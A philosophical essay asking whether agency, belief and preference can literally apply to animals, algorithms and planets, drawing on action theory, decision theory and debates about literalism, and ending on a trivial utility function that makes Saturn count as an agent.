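# Do agency, belief and preference apply beyond people? From humans to algorithms and planets

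## What agency, belief and preference mean when said of people

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, rather than merely move or be moved. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way. A preference is an attitude that ranks one outcome above another. People use these concepts to make sense of one another. For example, they might say that a woman took the bus because she thought the trains were on strike and preferred being late to walking. People formed these concepts with human beings in mind.

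People now use the same words to describe computer programs, simple organisms and even whole planets. The cases range from a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, to a decision algorithm that takes information and a set of options and returns a choice, to the planet Saturn, which can pass for an agent if the describer may choose its goals freely. We can ask whether each description is true and whether it is useful, and the answers may differ. Sailors who steer by the stars find it useful to treat them as lamps fixed to a sphere around the earth, although there is no such sphere. Most people would readily answer yes to both questions about a person, so the human case is the best place to learn what speakers are claiming when they use these words.

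### Acting and merely moving

A fire burning a log is active, but it does not act in the sense that a cat stalking a bird does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* starts with this contrast. It also describes a tradition, going back at least to Plato and Aristotle, that distinguishes intentional human actions, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater, from what cats and ants do. In this tradition, the difference is that people put their reasoning into practice.

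Two people can make the same movement when only one of them is doing it on purpose. The anthropologist Geertz, in *Thick Description*, borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which two boys each rapidly contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is signalling to a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, but only the second boy has winked. An ordinary blink is more like the twitch, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups blinking with coughing and sneezing as things a person in some minimal sense does while remaining passive. On Ryle's account, as Geertz reports it, winking is nothing more than contracting the eyelid on purpose where a public code makes that a signal.

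The most widely held account of what it means to do something on purpose comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who published it in 1963. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called such a pair of desire and belief the primary reason for the action. Now suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus has some, but that this is not why he went. Both pairs make the visit reasonable, but Davidson argued that only the first explains it, because only the first caused it.

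Some philosophers deny that reasons are causes, so they need another way to meet Davidson's challenge of distinguishing the reason a person acted on from other reasons the person had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one attempt, using the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. Health was her reason if she would have eaten it even if it had been bland, and would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy. Both sides agree that a reason can fit a person's behaviour without being the one they acted on, but they disagree about what else is required.

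Davidson also held that a single action can be described in many ways. If a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there, Davidson counts this as one action, intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. An onlooker can use any of these descriptions, but the man's wants and beliefs determine which ones his action is intentional under.

A movement may not be an action even when the right belief and desire cause it. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, though he never chose to let go. Among the many repairs philosophers have proposed, Harry Frankfurt's also considers whether the agent guides the movement while it happens, as a spider guides its legs across a table. This explains why the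 climber didn't act, but it also counts as agents creatures that may have no reasons for what they do. People who act for reasons mostly guide their own movements too, so human cases seldom require us to decide which of the two makes something an agent.

### Belief and desire

An account of action based on belief and desire is only as clear as those two notions. Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* defines it as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. A person is thinking about very few of her beliefs at any moment, and she believes she has a head even when it isn't on her mind. "Desire" is similarly broad, and covers wishes and hopes as well as cravings.

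Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is mistaken if it doesn't, whereas a desire that the world doesn't match is unsatisfied but not false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs with assertions and desires with commands.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of the difference between belief and desire. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be word for word the same. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains the difference by how each man corrects a mismatch between his list and the basket. The detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

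This is still a metaphor, and the philosopher Michael Smith tried to replace it with something exact. Suppose it looks to someone as if it is not raining. On Smith's account, a belief that it is raining will tend to disappear, while a desire for rain will tend to endure and dispose her to bring rain about, if she can. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, replied with counterexamples. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Sue, a fair-weather football fan, stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing.

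Smith might dismiss the case of Sue, since he spoke only of tendencies, but the driver is a harder case. The obvious repair is to require that the driver take the perception to be accurate. But taking something to be accurate is believing something about it, and belief is what Smith set out to explain. Sobel and Copp raise the same objection to accounts on which belief and desire differ in how they ought to respond rather than in how they do respond. They seem right that direction of fit does not define belief without already assuming the notion of belief. It sorts attitudes well once we know that we are dealing with attitudes, but finding out whether an unfamiliar object has any would take a further test.

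Belief and desire explain action only in combination. If you know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard she will be at tonight's party, you will predict that he stays away. You couldn't predict this from his belief or his desire alone. If he wanted to see Sally, the same belief would lead him to go.

Behaviour alone does not show what a person believes, because it also depends on what she wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet. If she leaves the umbrella at home, she may expect sunshine, or she may expect rain and enjoy it. In practice we can still work out what people believe, because we know a good deal about what they want and can ask them.

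### Credence and preference

Belief, as described so far, is all or nothing. In Jackson's (2019) example, she either believes that her car is in the parking lot or she does not. Elsewhere, Jackson lists three attitudes a person can take to a claim on this view: believing it, disbelieving it or withholding belief. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone certain of rain has credence 1 in it and someone wholly undecided has credence 0.5. Philosophers dispute whether belief is just high credence or a separate attitude. The degree often matters more for decisions, since two people who both believe a mushroom is safe may not both be sure enough to eat it.

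Preference differs from desire in being comparative. A person can want both tea and coffee, but to prefer tea is to rank it above coffee. People use the word loosely, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four main senses. His dog prefers ground beef to dry dog food, meaning that it enjoys the beef more. A politician prefers one policy to another, meaning that she judges it better. People call a hiring rule preferential when it favours some group. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad is only asking which she is choosing.

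Hausman argues that economists mostly use "preference" in a version of the politician's sense, and that they should. A preference in this sense is a total comparative evaluation, which takes in every consideration the agent judges relevant. It therefore differs from a passing desire. I may crave a fourth slice of cake and still prefer, all things considered, to go without it.

Such a preference is distinct from a choice. A diner who would rather have soup may order salad because he wrongly thinks the kitchen has run out of soup. Some economists nevertheless identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, a view called revealed preference theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferring is choosing, anyone who must choose between two options has a preference between them, whereas if preferring is judging, they may have none.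 For example, someone might have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and still tick a box if you insisted. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgement that explains choices, though revealed preference theory has recent defenders, at least for empirical economics.

A person's preferences rank outcomes, but the outcome they prefer may not be the one that is better for them. A father may prefer dying himself to letting his child die, and it would be strange to conclude that he expects to benefit.

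### Putting numbers on belief and preference

Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values bear on choice, gives each of these attitudes a mathematical counterpart. For belief there is a probability function, which assigns every possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1, in such a way that the numbers for a complete set of rival states add up to 1. For preference there is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for what the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If act A leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in S₂ and so on, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines it as

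EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

where Cr stands for credence and U for utility. A rational agent, on this theory, picks an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

The person with the umbrella has a credence of 0.3 in rain and so 0.7 in dry weather. For her, a dry walk with nothing to carry has utility 1 and getting wet has utility 0. Carrying the umbrella is a mild nuisance, with utility 0.8 whatever the weather.

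| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

She should take the umbrella, even though she thinks it will probably stay dry. Leaving it at home would be better only if her credence in rain fell below 0.2.

One way to get a number like 0.8 comes from Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. She is offered a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and the odds are adjusted until she no longer cares whether she gets the gamble or the umbrella. If that happens when the gamble gives her a 0.8 chance of the dry, unburdened walk and a 0.2 chance of a soaking, the umbrella has utility 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two ends of the scale are arbitrary. If all her utilities are multiplied by ten and increased by five, taking the umbrella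 still wins, by 13 to 12. But the relative spacing of the outcomes matters. If the umbrella's utility were 0.6 instead of 0.8, she would rank the three outcomes in the same order but should leave the umbrella behind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that nothing in the mathematics requires the probabilities to be anyone's degrees of belief. They could be objective chances, and the utilities could measure how good outcomes are rather than how much anyone prefers them. So using a probability function in a calculation is not by itself evidence that anything has beliefs.

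*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the name "the problem of intentionality" for the question of what makes it true that, for example, a person's credence in rain is 0.3. If people are large swarms of particles, what about such a swarm could make it true that it believes in extraterrestrial life? The textbook starts with a rough description, on which credences capture how an agent takes the world to be and utilities capture how she would like it to be. The theory then makes these notions more precise, much as Newton's laws fix what "mass" and "force" mean without defining either. Some philosophers hold that having certain beliefs and desires is simply acting in a way that would make sense in light of them. They can appeal to representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, she can be described as maximising expected utility.

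### Describing choices and advising on them

Economists have often used expected utility theory to describe, or at least predict, how people choose, though philosophers more often use it to advise people how they should choose. People depart from the theory's predictions in many real situations. This counts heavily against it as a description but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, does not settle whether people ought to choose that way. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rival theories, lists objections to the theory as advice, including the difficulty of comparing some goods and an aversion to risk that may be reasonable.

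Suppose our walker leaves the umbrella at home. Someone using the theory to describe her will conclude that the model is wrong and may lower the umbrella's utility to 0.6, just as the detective corrects his list to match the basket. Someone using it to advise her will keep the numbers, if they really are hers, and tell her that she has made a mistake, as one might tell a shopper to change what is in the basket to match her list.

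If the describer may adjust a person's utilities after every choice, without checking them against anything else he knows about her, he will never be wrong, but he will never predict anything either. Advice makes sense only for something that can weigh its options and act on the result. Decision theorists tend to include this ability in their definition of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, uses "agent" for an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually an individual person.

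## Whether words made for people can be literally true of other things

Biologists now write in scientific journals that plants make decisions, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. The philosopher Carrie Figdor examines such sentences in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), and *Cognition beyond the human domain* (García Rodríguez, 2020) sets out the ways of reading them. They could be nonsense, metaphors, or literal statements in which an old word has taken on a new sense. Or "decide" could mean the same thing for a plant as it does for a person, in which case we can ask whether the plant really decides.

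### Creatures that behave as people do

In section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarks that we can speak of sensation, sight or consciousness "only of a living human being and what resembles (behaves like)" one. He is answering an imagined critic who accuses him of thinking that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. According to *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024), he claims only that pain-behaviour must make sense for a creature that is in pain, whether or not it can behave that way at the time. For example, a surgical patient completely paralysed by curare may be in pain and show nothing.

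The resemblance need not be close. *'Only of a Living Human Being'* (2021) opens with a giant squid in a television programme. The squid's response to a threat immediately struck the writer as fear. A squid's body is quite unlike a person's, so the writer must have been responding to its behaviour.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker turned Wittgenstein's remark against brain science. Bennett and Hacker (2003), in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, complain that Francis Crick has the brain believing things, Colin Blakemore has it knowing them and Antonio Damasio has it making decisions. They call this the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". It consists in ascribing to a part of an animal something that only the whole animal can do or have. A woman needs her brain in order to decide, as she needs it in order to take a walk, but she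 is the one who decides and walks. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A psychological word makes sense only where something a creature does could count for or against applying it.
2. What counts is behaviour in its circumstances, such as crying out, hesitating or reaching for an apple.
3. A brain does none of these things.
4. So "the brain decides" is not false but senseless, and no experiment could confirm it.

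The circumstances matter because the same neural firing might accompany signing a cheque, giving an autograph or witnessing a will. You could record everything that happens inside a person's body and still not know which of these they did. Ryle's two boys, one of whom winks while the other only twitches, are a similar case.

Figdor replies that there is no such fallacy. In the comments under *2. The Evidence*, a blog post about her book, she borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Planets rotate, and so do the atomic nuclei inside them, so a whole and its parts can engage in the same activity even though no planet is made of smaller planets.

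This refutes any general rule against using one verb for a whole and its parts, but Bennett and Hacker don't need such a rule. We know what would show that a nucleus rotates, but they deny that we know what would show that a brain decides. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, even grant that the "fallacy" is not strictly a fallacy, because it is a misapplied word rather than a bad argument, though it leads to bad arguments. Figdor's better reply targets the second premise. She holds that biologists now have another test for deciding, which is whether a mathematical model of decision-making fits, and that the rules for using the word have changed to include this test.

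The charge about parts and wholes also doesn't apply to bacteria, algorithms or planets, because they are not parts of a person. Anyone who denies them beliefs on Wittgenstein's grounds has to rely on how little they behave like people.

### Figdor's argument from shared models

Figdor calls her position literalism, the view that scientists who say that a fly decides or a neuron prefers mean it literally, and are referring to the same thing as when they say it of a person. In *1. The Problem*, another of her posts, she compares the change in how such words are used to what the periodic table did for words like "gold". People first identified gold by its look, and chemists later found a better standard. She expects science to do the same for "decide", so that human deciding becomes one case among many. Literalism leaves open whether such claims about flies and neurons are true. Figdor insists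 only that they could be, though she also thinks the present evidence favours many of them.

Her main evidence comes from models such as the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed for quick choices between two options. Suppose someone has to say whether a blurred picture contains a face. In the model, the person keeps a running tally that moves up with evidence for a face and down with evidence against. The tally fluctuates because the evidence is noisy, and the person answers when it reaches an upper or lower threshold. "Drift" is the average speed at which the tally moves towards the right answer, so a more blurred picture means a lower drift.

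In the simplest version, the tally starts at 0, the thresholds are at +*a* and −*a*, the drift is *v*, and the noise has a standard size of 1. The probability of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*)), and the average time taken is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

| Drift (*v*) | Threshold (*a*) | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
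| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

When the picture gets harder, she is slower and makes more mistakes. She can regain the lost accuracy by requiring more evidence before she answers, but then she takes more than three times as long.

Fruit flies show a similar pattern. *Why I am not a Literalist* (Drayson, 2020) describes an experiment in which DasGupta and colleagues trained flies to tell a stronger concentration of an odour from a weaker one. The flies did worse when the two concentrations were more alike, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene, which is associated with motor and speech disorders in humans, took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy.

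Figdor builds her argument on an old one for the existence of other people's minds:

1. When I choose, my decision-making processes cause what I do.
2. One quantitative model fits both my choices and those of others, including fruit flies.
3. Either the model describes decision-making in all of us, or I am a special case and its terms need another reading for everyone else.
4. The first option is better, because it explains all the cases in the same way.
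5. So the others probably have decision-making processes too.

She thinks that anyone who accepts the old argument about other people should accept this one, since the two differ only in who the "others" are. García Rodríguez answers that the old argument is weaker than it looks. He imagines a world where people lived among automata that look and act just like them, and all the people but one have died. The survivor wrongly concludes that his neighbours have minds, because that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour. We can use similar behaviour to infer which mental state someone is in if we already grant that he has a mind, but similar behaviour alone cannot establish that he has one.

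Figdor comes close to conceding this in the book. García Rodríguez quotes her remark that the fruit-fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". The experimenters assumed that flies make decisions and asked whether a mutation changed how they do it.

Drayson objects that a model can fit two things that differ in kind. Engineers can predict the flow of road traffic with equations for fluids, because flow varies with density in the same way in both, but traffic is not a liquid. The same problem arises with one of Figdor's own examples, the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how populations of sharks and cod rise and fall together. Researchers have since applied them to foxes and rabbits, and to wages and jobs. We know that foxes prey on rabbits because we can watch them do it. The equations alone don't show predation, since they also apply to wages and jobs, which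 don't prey on each other.

Figdor says the fit of a model is only prima facie evidence, so she could reply that we have other evidence against predation in the case of wages. But Drayson thinks we also have other evidence about flies. Psychologists also model decision-making as setting a goal, retrieving options from long-term memory and picking a rule for comparing them, and those models have not been successfully applied to flies. Figdor suspects that such models use an elaborate human thinker as the standard. Drayson points out that the drift-diffusion model, too, was built to describe people.

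Another objection is that the model may not use "decision" in its everyday sense, even when psychologists apply it to students pressing keys. Smortchkova notes in *Pieces of Mind*, her review of the book, that the model is already a highly abstract version of what people do when they decide. If the two senses do differ, Figdor has shown that one scientific concept covers both students and flies, but the everyday concept may still cover only the students.

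García Rodríguez offers another way to keep the words literal. He suggests that all cases of cognition may have no single feature in common, and that a process counts as cognitive if it has some features from an open-ended list, such as flexible behaviour, conscious feeling or a place in a web of beliefs and desires. People are typical members of the category because they have nearly all of these features, while bacteria are marginal members because they have few. This fits our hesitation over bacteria better than literalism does. But he allows a single feature to be enough, and his list includes fitting a mathematical model, so a computer running the drift-diffusion equations would seem to count as cognitive too.

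### Talking as if

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle distinguishes intrinsic from derived "intentionality", the philosophers' term for being about or directed at something. A thirsty man's desire to drink has intrinsic intentionality because it is directed at drinking regardless of what anyone says about it. The French sentence for "I am thirsty" has derived intentionality because it is about thirst only through French speakers' use of it. A gardener who says that his lawn is thirsty means that it is behaving as if it were thirsty, though it has no thirst. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, and he does not regard it as a kind of intentionality.

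Searle argues that really wanting something must differ from behaving as if one wanted it, because he thinks denying the difference has an absurd result. Water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were cleverly picking the easiest route. If behaving that way were enough for wanting, water would want things, and so would practically everything else, since almost anything can be seen as pursuing some goal.

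The argument shows that there must be a line somewhere, but not which side of it a fruit fly falls on. Figdor raises this problem for everyone who reads the new biology as metaphor. García Rodríguez reports that Figdor finds the usual linguistic tests for metaphor inconclusive unless we assume from the start that "decide" has a specifically human core. Searle ties intrinsic intentionality to consciousness, so he can answer that the line depends on a connection with consciousness. But finding out whether a fly is conscious is at least as hard as finding out whether it decides.

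Water is an easier case, because we can stop saying that it wants things without losing any ability to predict what it does. We can predict where a stream will go and how fast it will move from gravity and the shape of the ground. Saying "it wants to get down" doesn't help us predict its speed.

### New words with old spellings

On the technical-term view, a field often gives words like "agent" and "decide" a definition that picks out a different property from the everyday one. Using the word in the field's sense then implies nothing about the everyday property. Physicists, for example, use "work" to mean energy transferred by a force. Similarly, when economists call households and firms agents, or computer scientists call some programs agents, they may not be making any claim about minds, even a metaphorical one.

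In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, the computer scientist Jan Bergstra (2012) claims that software agents choose without deciding, a claim that depends heavily on his definition of a decision. For him, a decision is an act that someone performs in a definite role, with explicit intentions and expectations, and that produces a piece of information for others to act on. Signing a contract for a second-hand car is a decision in this sense. A driver who sees the lights turn red and works out whether to brake has not taken a decision but only, in Bergstra's terms, determined an action. Software agents constantly determine actions. They could in principle take decisions as well, but they would need to keep track of explicit intentions and occupy a role with some authority. In 2012 Bergstra found that hard to imagine unless the software was impersonating a person.

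Bergstra admits that his definition is exotic. Under it, animals never make decisions, and neither do people when they act in real time, so it does not separate minds from machines. Much of his conclusion comes from reserving the word "decision" for something close to paperwork, though it sounds like a discovery about software. His approach is still tidy, because he names the broader activity separately and readers can see what he is claiming.

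Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, instead define agency broadly, as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including representing one's surroundings, having goals and learning from mistakes. They call both a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust lowly agents. On their view, a grain of sand drifting in the current is not an agent, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva. Under Bergstra's definition, neither the larva nor the vacuum cleaner decides anything, but Bergstra need not disagree with Chai and Railton about either of them.

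*4. The Technical View, and Summing Up* describes two versions of the technical-term view, which Figdor considers the strongest rival to her own. When biologists say that a fly "decides", the word refers only to outward behaviour in the first version, and to a lesser form of what people do in the second. She objects that neither version gives a principled reason for changing the word's meaning only when the subject isn't human. A mantis shrimp's eyes work very differently from ours, but we don't say that it "sees" only in a behavioural or diluted sense.

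This objection is good when scientists apply the same model to people and to flies without mentioning any change of meaning. It has less force against Bergstra, or against an economist who states what she means by "agent", so we have to check each use separately. It is a mistake to introduce a word under a thin definition and then draw a conclusion that depends on its everyday meaning. For example, machines do work in the physicist's sense, but this doesn't show that they deserve time off as workers do.

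### Seeing shrimps and the horror of a vacuum

Figdor's comparison with sight is useful because that extension succeeded. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* she notes that we understand vision from our own case and yet accept that other animals really have it. Other extensions failed, such as natural philosophers' explanation of suction by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. If you fill a long tube with mercury and upend it in a bowl of mercury, a column about 76 centimetres high stays up, as though nature were unwilling to leave the top of the tube empty. Evangelista Torricelli proposed that the weight of the surrounding air holds the column up. In 1648 Florin Périer, at the request of his brother-in-law Blaise Pascal, took such a tube up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain, and found that the column was shorter at the top, where there is less air above.

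People still say literally that shrimps see, but no longer that nature abhors a vacuum, because saying that an animal sees implies more than the behaviour that prompted the claim. Shrimps are also more like us than nature is, but that isn't the reason. An animal that sees should have organs that respond to light, and should do worse in the dark or with those organs covered. These predictions can be checked separately, and they hold for many animals. Nature's horror of a vacuum gave no reason to expect a barometer's column of mercury to be shorter on a mountain. Once the weight of the air explained both the column and its change in height, the horror had nothing left to explain, and people dropped it, as they dropped the souls once thought to move the planets.

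By this standard, "decide" does fairly well for fruit flies. The word led experimenters to measure how long the flies took as well as what they chose, and a single model linked the two. But they confirmed only that something in the fly accumulates evidence up to a threshold, which is one part of what we expect of a person who decides. We also expect a person to have weighed reasons, and often to be able to tell us what they were, and the experiment gives no sign of either in the fly. Figdor allows that some psychological words may never earn a place in science, just as orichalcum, a legendary metal, has no place in the periodic table. Others may apply only in part.

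### An algorithm and a planet

On Wittgenstein's view, and on Bennett and Hacker's, it makes no sense to ask whether a decision algorithm has beliefs, because a procedure does not behave in any way until something runs it. The question would make sense for a machine running the algorithm only if the machine acted a good deal like a living creature. A planet does nothing that could count as hesitating or changing its mind, so on their view it is meaningless, rather than false, to say that it wants to keep to its orbit.

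For now, Figdor restricts literalism to living things, but she says that this restriction rests on current evidence and that advances in artificial intelligence may remove it. The evidence would have to differ in kind from the evidence about flies, however. She gives weight to the drift-diffusion model's fit to flies because scientists don't control whether it fits. If a programmer writes the model's equations into a program, the program's choices will fit them perfectly, so the fit doesn't show whether the program decides. The closest case to a planet that she discusses is a body of water. According to Drayson, Figdor allows that if the model fitted the water, this would be some evidence that the water makes decisions, but that scientists would have legitimate reasons to reject that conclusion.

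Under Searle's division, the words "rain likely" printed by a program have derived intentionality. They are about rain because people built the program and read its output that way. Any wish the program seems to have to keep us dry is only as-if intentionality. A planet that "wants" to stay in orbit also has only as-if intentionality, like water running downhill.

On the technical-term view, we can call the program an agent as soon as we state a definition that it meets. By Chai and Railton's list, a planet is much like the drifting grain of sand, but someone else could define "agent" loosely enough to include it. That person would not be wrong about the planet, but could not infer that it has beliefs or preferences unless the definition required them and the person had shown that the planet has them.

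## Saturn described as an agent

Decision theory's rule for rational choice can be turned into a test that counts as an agent anything whose behaviour maximises some utility function. This test is so loose that Saturn passes it just by orbiting the Sun, and everything else passes too.

### A utility function for any path

We can assign a utility to every path we could draw for Saturn over the next century, including ones that physics forbids, such as a figure of eight or a straight line to the nearest star. If we give the path Saturn will actually take a utility of 1 and every other path 0, then Saturn maximises utility.

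The trick works for anything that has a policy, meaning a complete rule for what it does after each possible history of inputs. Saturn's inputs are the pulls of the Sun and other bodies, and its outputs are its movements. The general proof is short:

1. Take any system and call its policy π. Assume for now that π leaves nothing to chance.
2. Give a history utility 1 if every output in it is the one that π prescribes, given the inputs up to that point. Give it utility 0 if even one output differs.
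3. The system follows π, so it produces only histories with utility 1, whatever inputs it meets.
4. Its expected utility is therefore 1, whatever the probabilities of those inputs.
5. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can have a higher expected utility.

If the system behaves partly at random, as a lump of uranium does, step 2 should give utility 1 to every history the policy could produce. The system still scores 1 every time, although other policies may tie with it.

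The proof assumes only that the system does something, which can include sitting still. *Consequentialists*, a blog post that sets out the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of agents, constructs nearly the same function for a rock, scoring whatever the rock did at each moment above anything else it might have done. According to the post, this result is why many people have a low opinion of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best-known representation theorem. The theorem does not require utility functions to be simple, so someone describing a system can always write one that fits.

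### What the description costs

One way to see what is wrong with the trivial function is to count the bits needed to state it. If we divide Saturn's orbit into twelve equal sectors and record which one Saturn is in about every two and a half years, a twelfth of its orbital period, each observation takes log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. Ten observations take about 36 bits, enough to single out one sequence from some 62 billion.

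An astronomer can be briefer: "Start in sector 4 and move on by one each time." If she and her reader have agreed that her message will give a starting sector and a fixed number of sectors to move, each takes 3.58 bits and the whole message takes about 7. Her message also gives the eleventh position, which the list doesn't include.

The real law of motion is longer than this toy rule. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 500 bits to write out. At 3.58 bits per observation, the list becomes longer than the law plus a starting sector after about 140 observations, or nearly 350 years. With more precise measurements, this would happen much sooner. The same 500-bit law also describes the motion of Jupiter and of a dropped plate.

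The utility description has to specify which path gets utility 1, so it must contain either the list or the rule. It also needs an instruction, *m* bits long, to take the path with the highest utility.

| Description of the ten positions | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| List of sectors | 36 |
| Starting sector and rule | 7 |
| Utility function containing the list, plus a maximiser | 36 + *m* |
| Utility function containing the rule, plus a maximiser | 7 + *m* |

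Each utility description gives the same predictions as the list or rule inside it, so the utilities and the maximiser add no information about where Saturn will be.

*Consequentialists* proposes a repair along these lines, which favours simple utility functions over complicated ones and counts something as an agent only insofar as a simple one predicts its behaviour. The post holds that no simple utility function predicts a rock well, but this seems wrong as it stands, because "1 for staying put unless something pushes you, 0 for anything else" is simple and does predict rocks well. Saturn's function is simple too, once it contains the rule instead of the list. The repair needs a comparison with the best description that leaves goals out, which is roughly what probabilistic tests for agents provide.

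Lengths also depend on the language. In a language where every message begins with an unwritten "maximise the following", *m* is zero, and the plain rule may need an extra bit or two to cancel the instruction. Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that favours hypotheses with short programs, has the same problem. A crank could pick a programming language in which the shortest program that fits the evidence predicts that Canada will invade the United States. *Consequentialists* quotes the reply that no method can prevent bad choices, but a good one makes them obvious.

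That reply works well against the crank, though less well here, because a language with a built-in maximiser isn't bizarre, and economists use something close to one. But changing the language adds or removes a fixed number of bits, however long the record grows. So the count shows that goals don't help us predict Saturn, though it doesn't quite prove that Saturn has none.

Another test in the post is to put a hundred-dollar bill on the rock. Money is useful for almost any goal, but the rock does nothing with it and anyone can take it back. A cat would also ignore the bill, but not a sardine, so the tester needs some idea of what would be useful to the thing being tested. The post allows for this by including any other obviously helpful resource nearby. It is hard to think of one for Saturn, because if its goal is to follow whatever path it does follow, nothing could help or hinder it.

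### Is low action a goal?

A physicist can suggest a better candidate for Saturn's goal, one that we don't have to copy from Saturn's path. Throw a one-kilogram ball straight up so that it returns to your hand two seconds later. At each moment, take the ball's kinetic energy, which depends on its speed, and subtract its potential energy, which depends on its height. Add up the result over the whole flight, and you have a quantity that physicists call the action:

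S = ∫ (kinetic energy − potential energy) dt

If we round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball rises 5 metres. We can compare this flight with imaginary ones that also last two seconds but have all their heights scaled up or down.

| Greatest height | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 m (the ball stays in your hand) | 0 |
| 4.5 m | −33.0 |
| 5 m (the actual flight) | −33.3 |
| 5.5 m | −33.0 |
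| 10 m | 0 |

Time spent high up lowers the action, but the ball has to move faster to get higher in the same two seconds, which raises the action. The ball's actual path is the one with the lowest action. The same calculation, with the Sun's gravity instead of the Earth's, gives Saturn's path between two given places at two given times.

The bit count doesn't rule out this proposal, because the principle of least action yields the same orbits as Newton's law and need not take longer to state. Soklakov, in *Occam's Razor as a Formal Basis for a Physical Theory*, even uses a preference for simplicity to explain the general form of the quantity that we add up to get the action. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who proposed an early version of the principle in the 1740s, already saw purpose in it. He took it as evidence of a wise creator, though that would make the purpose God's rather than Saturn's.

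But the name is misleading, because the action isn't always least. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When Action Is Not Least*, explain that the action is a minimum for short enough stretches of a path, but may be only stationary for longer ones. Stationary means that a tiny change to the path makes practically no difference to the action, just as a tiny step makes practically no difference to your height at the top of a mountain pass, which is neither the highest point around nor the lowest.

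Flights round the globe work in a similar way. A pilot who flies from Quito to Nairobi without turning left or right takes the shortest route, provided she sets off in the right direction. If she sets off the opposite way and never turns, she will still reach Nairobi, but she could have shortened the trip by bending her route to one side. A route without turns can be shortened like this once it goes more than halfway round the world.

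Saturn's path, too, has the least action of any nearby path only for the first half of its orbit. If a second planet started with Saturn on an orbit tilted slightly about the line through the Sun and their starting point, the two would meet again on the far side of the Sun about fifteen years later. Over any longer stretch, some nearby paths have a lower action than Saturn's. If Saturn wanted to keep its action low, it would succeed for about fifteen years and then start to miss paths with lower action.

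If we say instead that Saturn's goal is to make its action stationary, this doesn't rank the paths that fail to do so, because a path's action is either stationary or not. We could give utility 1 to paths with stationary action and 0 to the rest, but that is the trivial function again, with the law of motion written into it in another form.

The principle also compares only paths that start and finish at the same places and times, so it implies nothing about where Saturn would prefer to end up, which is what most goals are about. A commuter may prefer one route to work over another, but she normally also has preferences about where to go.

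### What a planet could do

Several of these issues came up in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, in the comments on Anna Salamon's *Decision theory: an outline of some upcoming posts*. Salamon asked why anyone would build an agent that uses concepts like "could" and "should", rather than a look-up table or a jumble of wires. An agent that uses these concepts considers several actions, estimates the consequences of each, and takes the one it rates highest.

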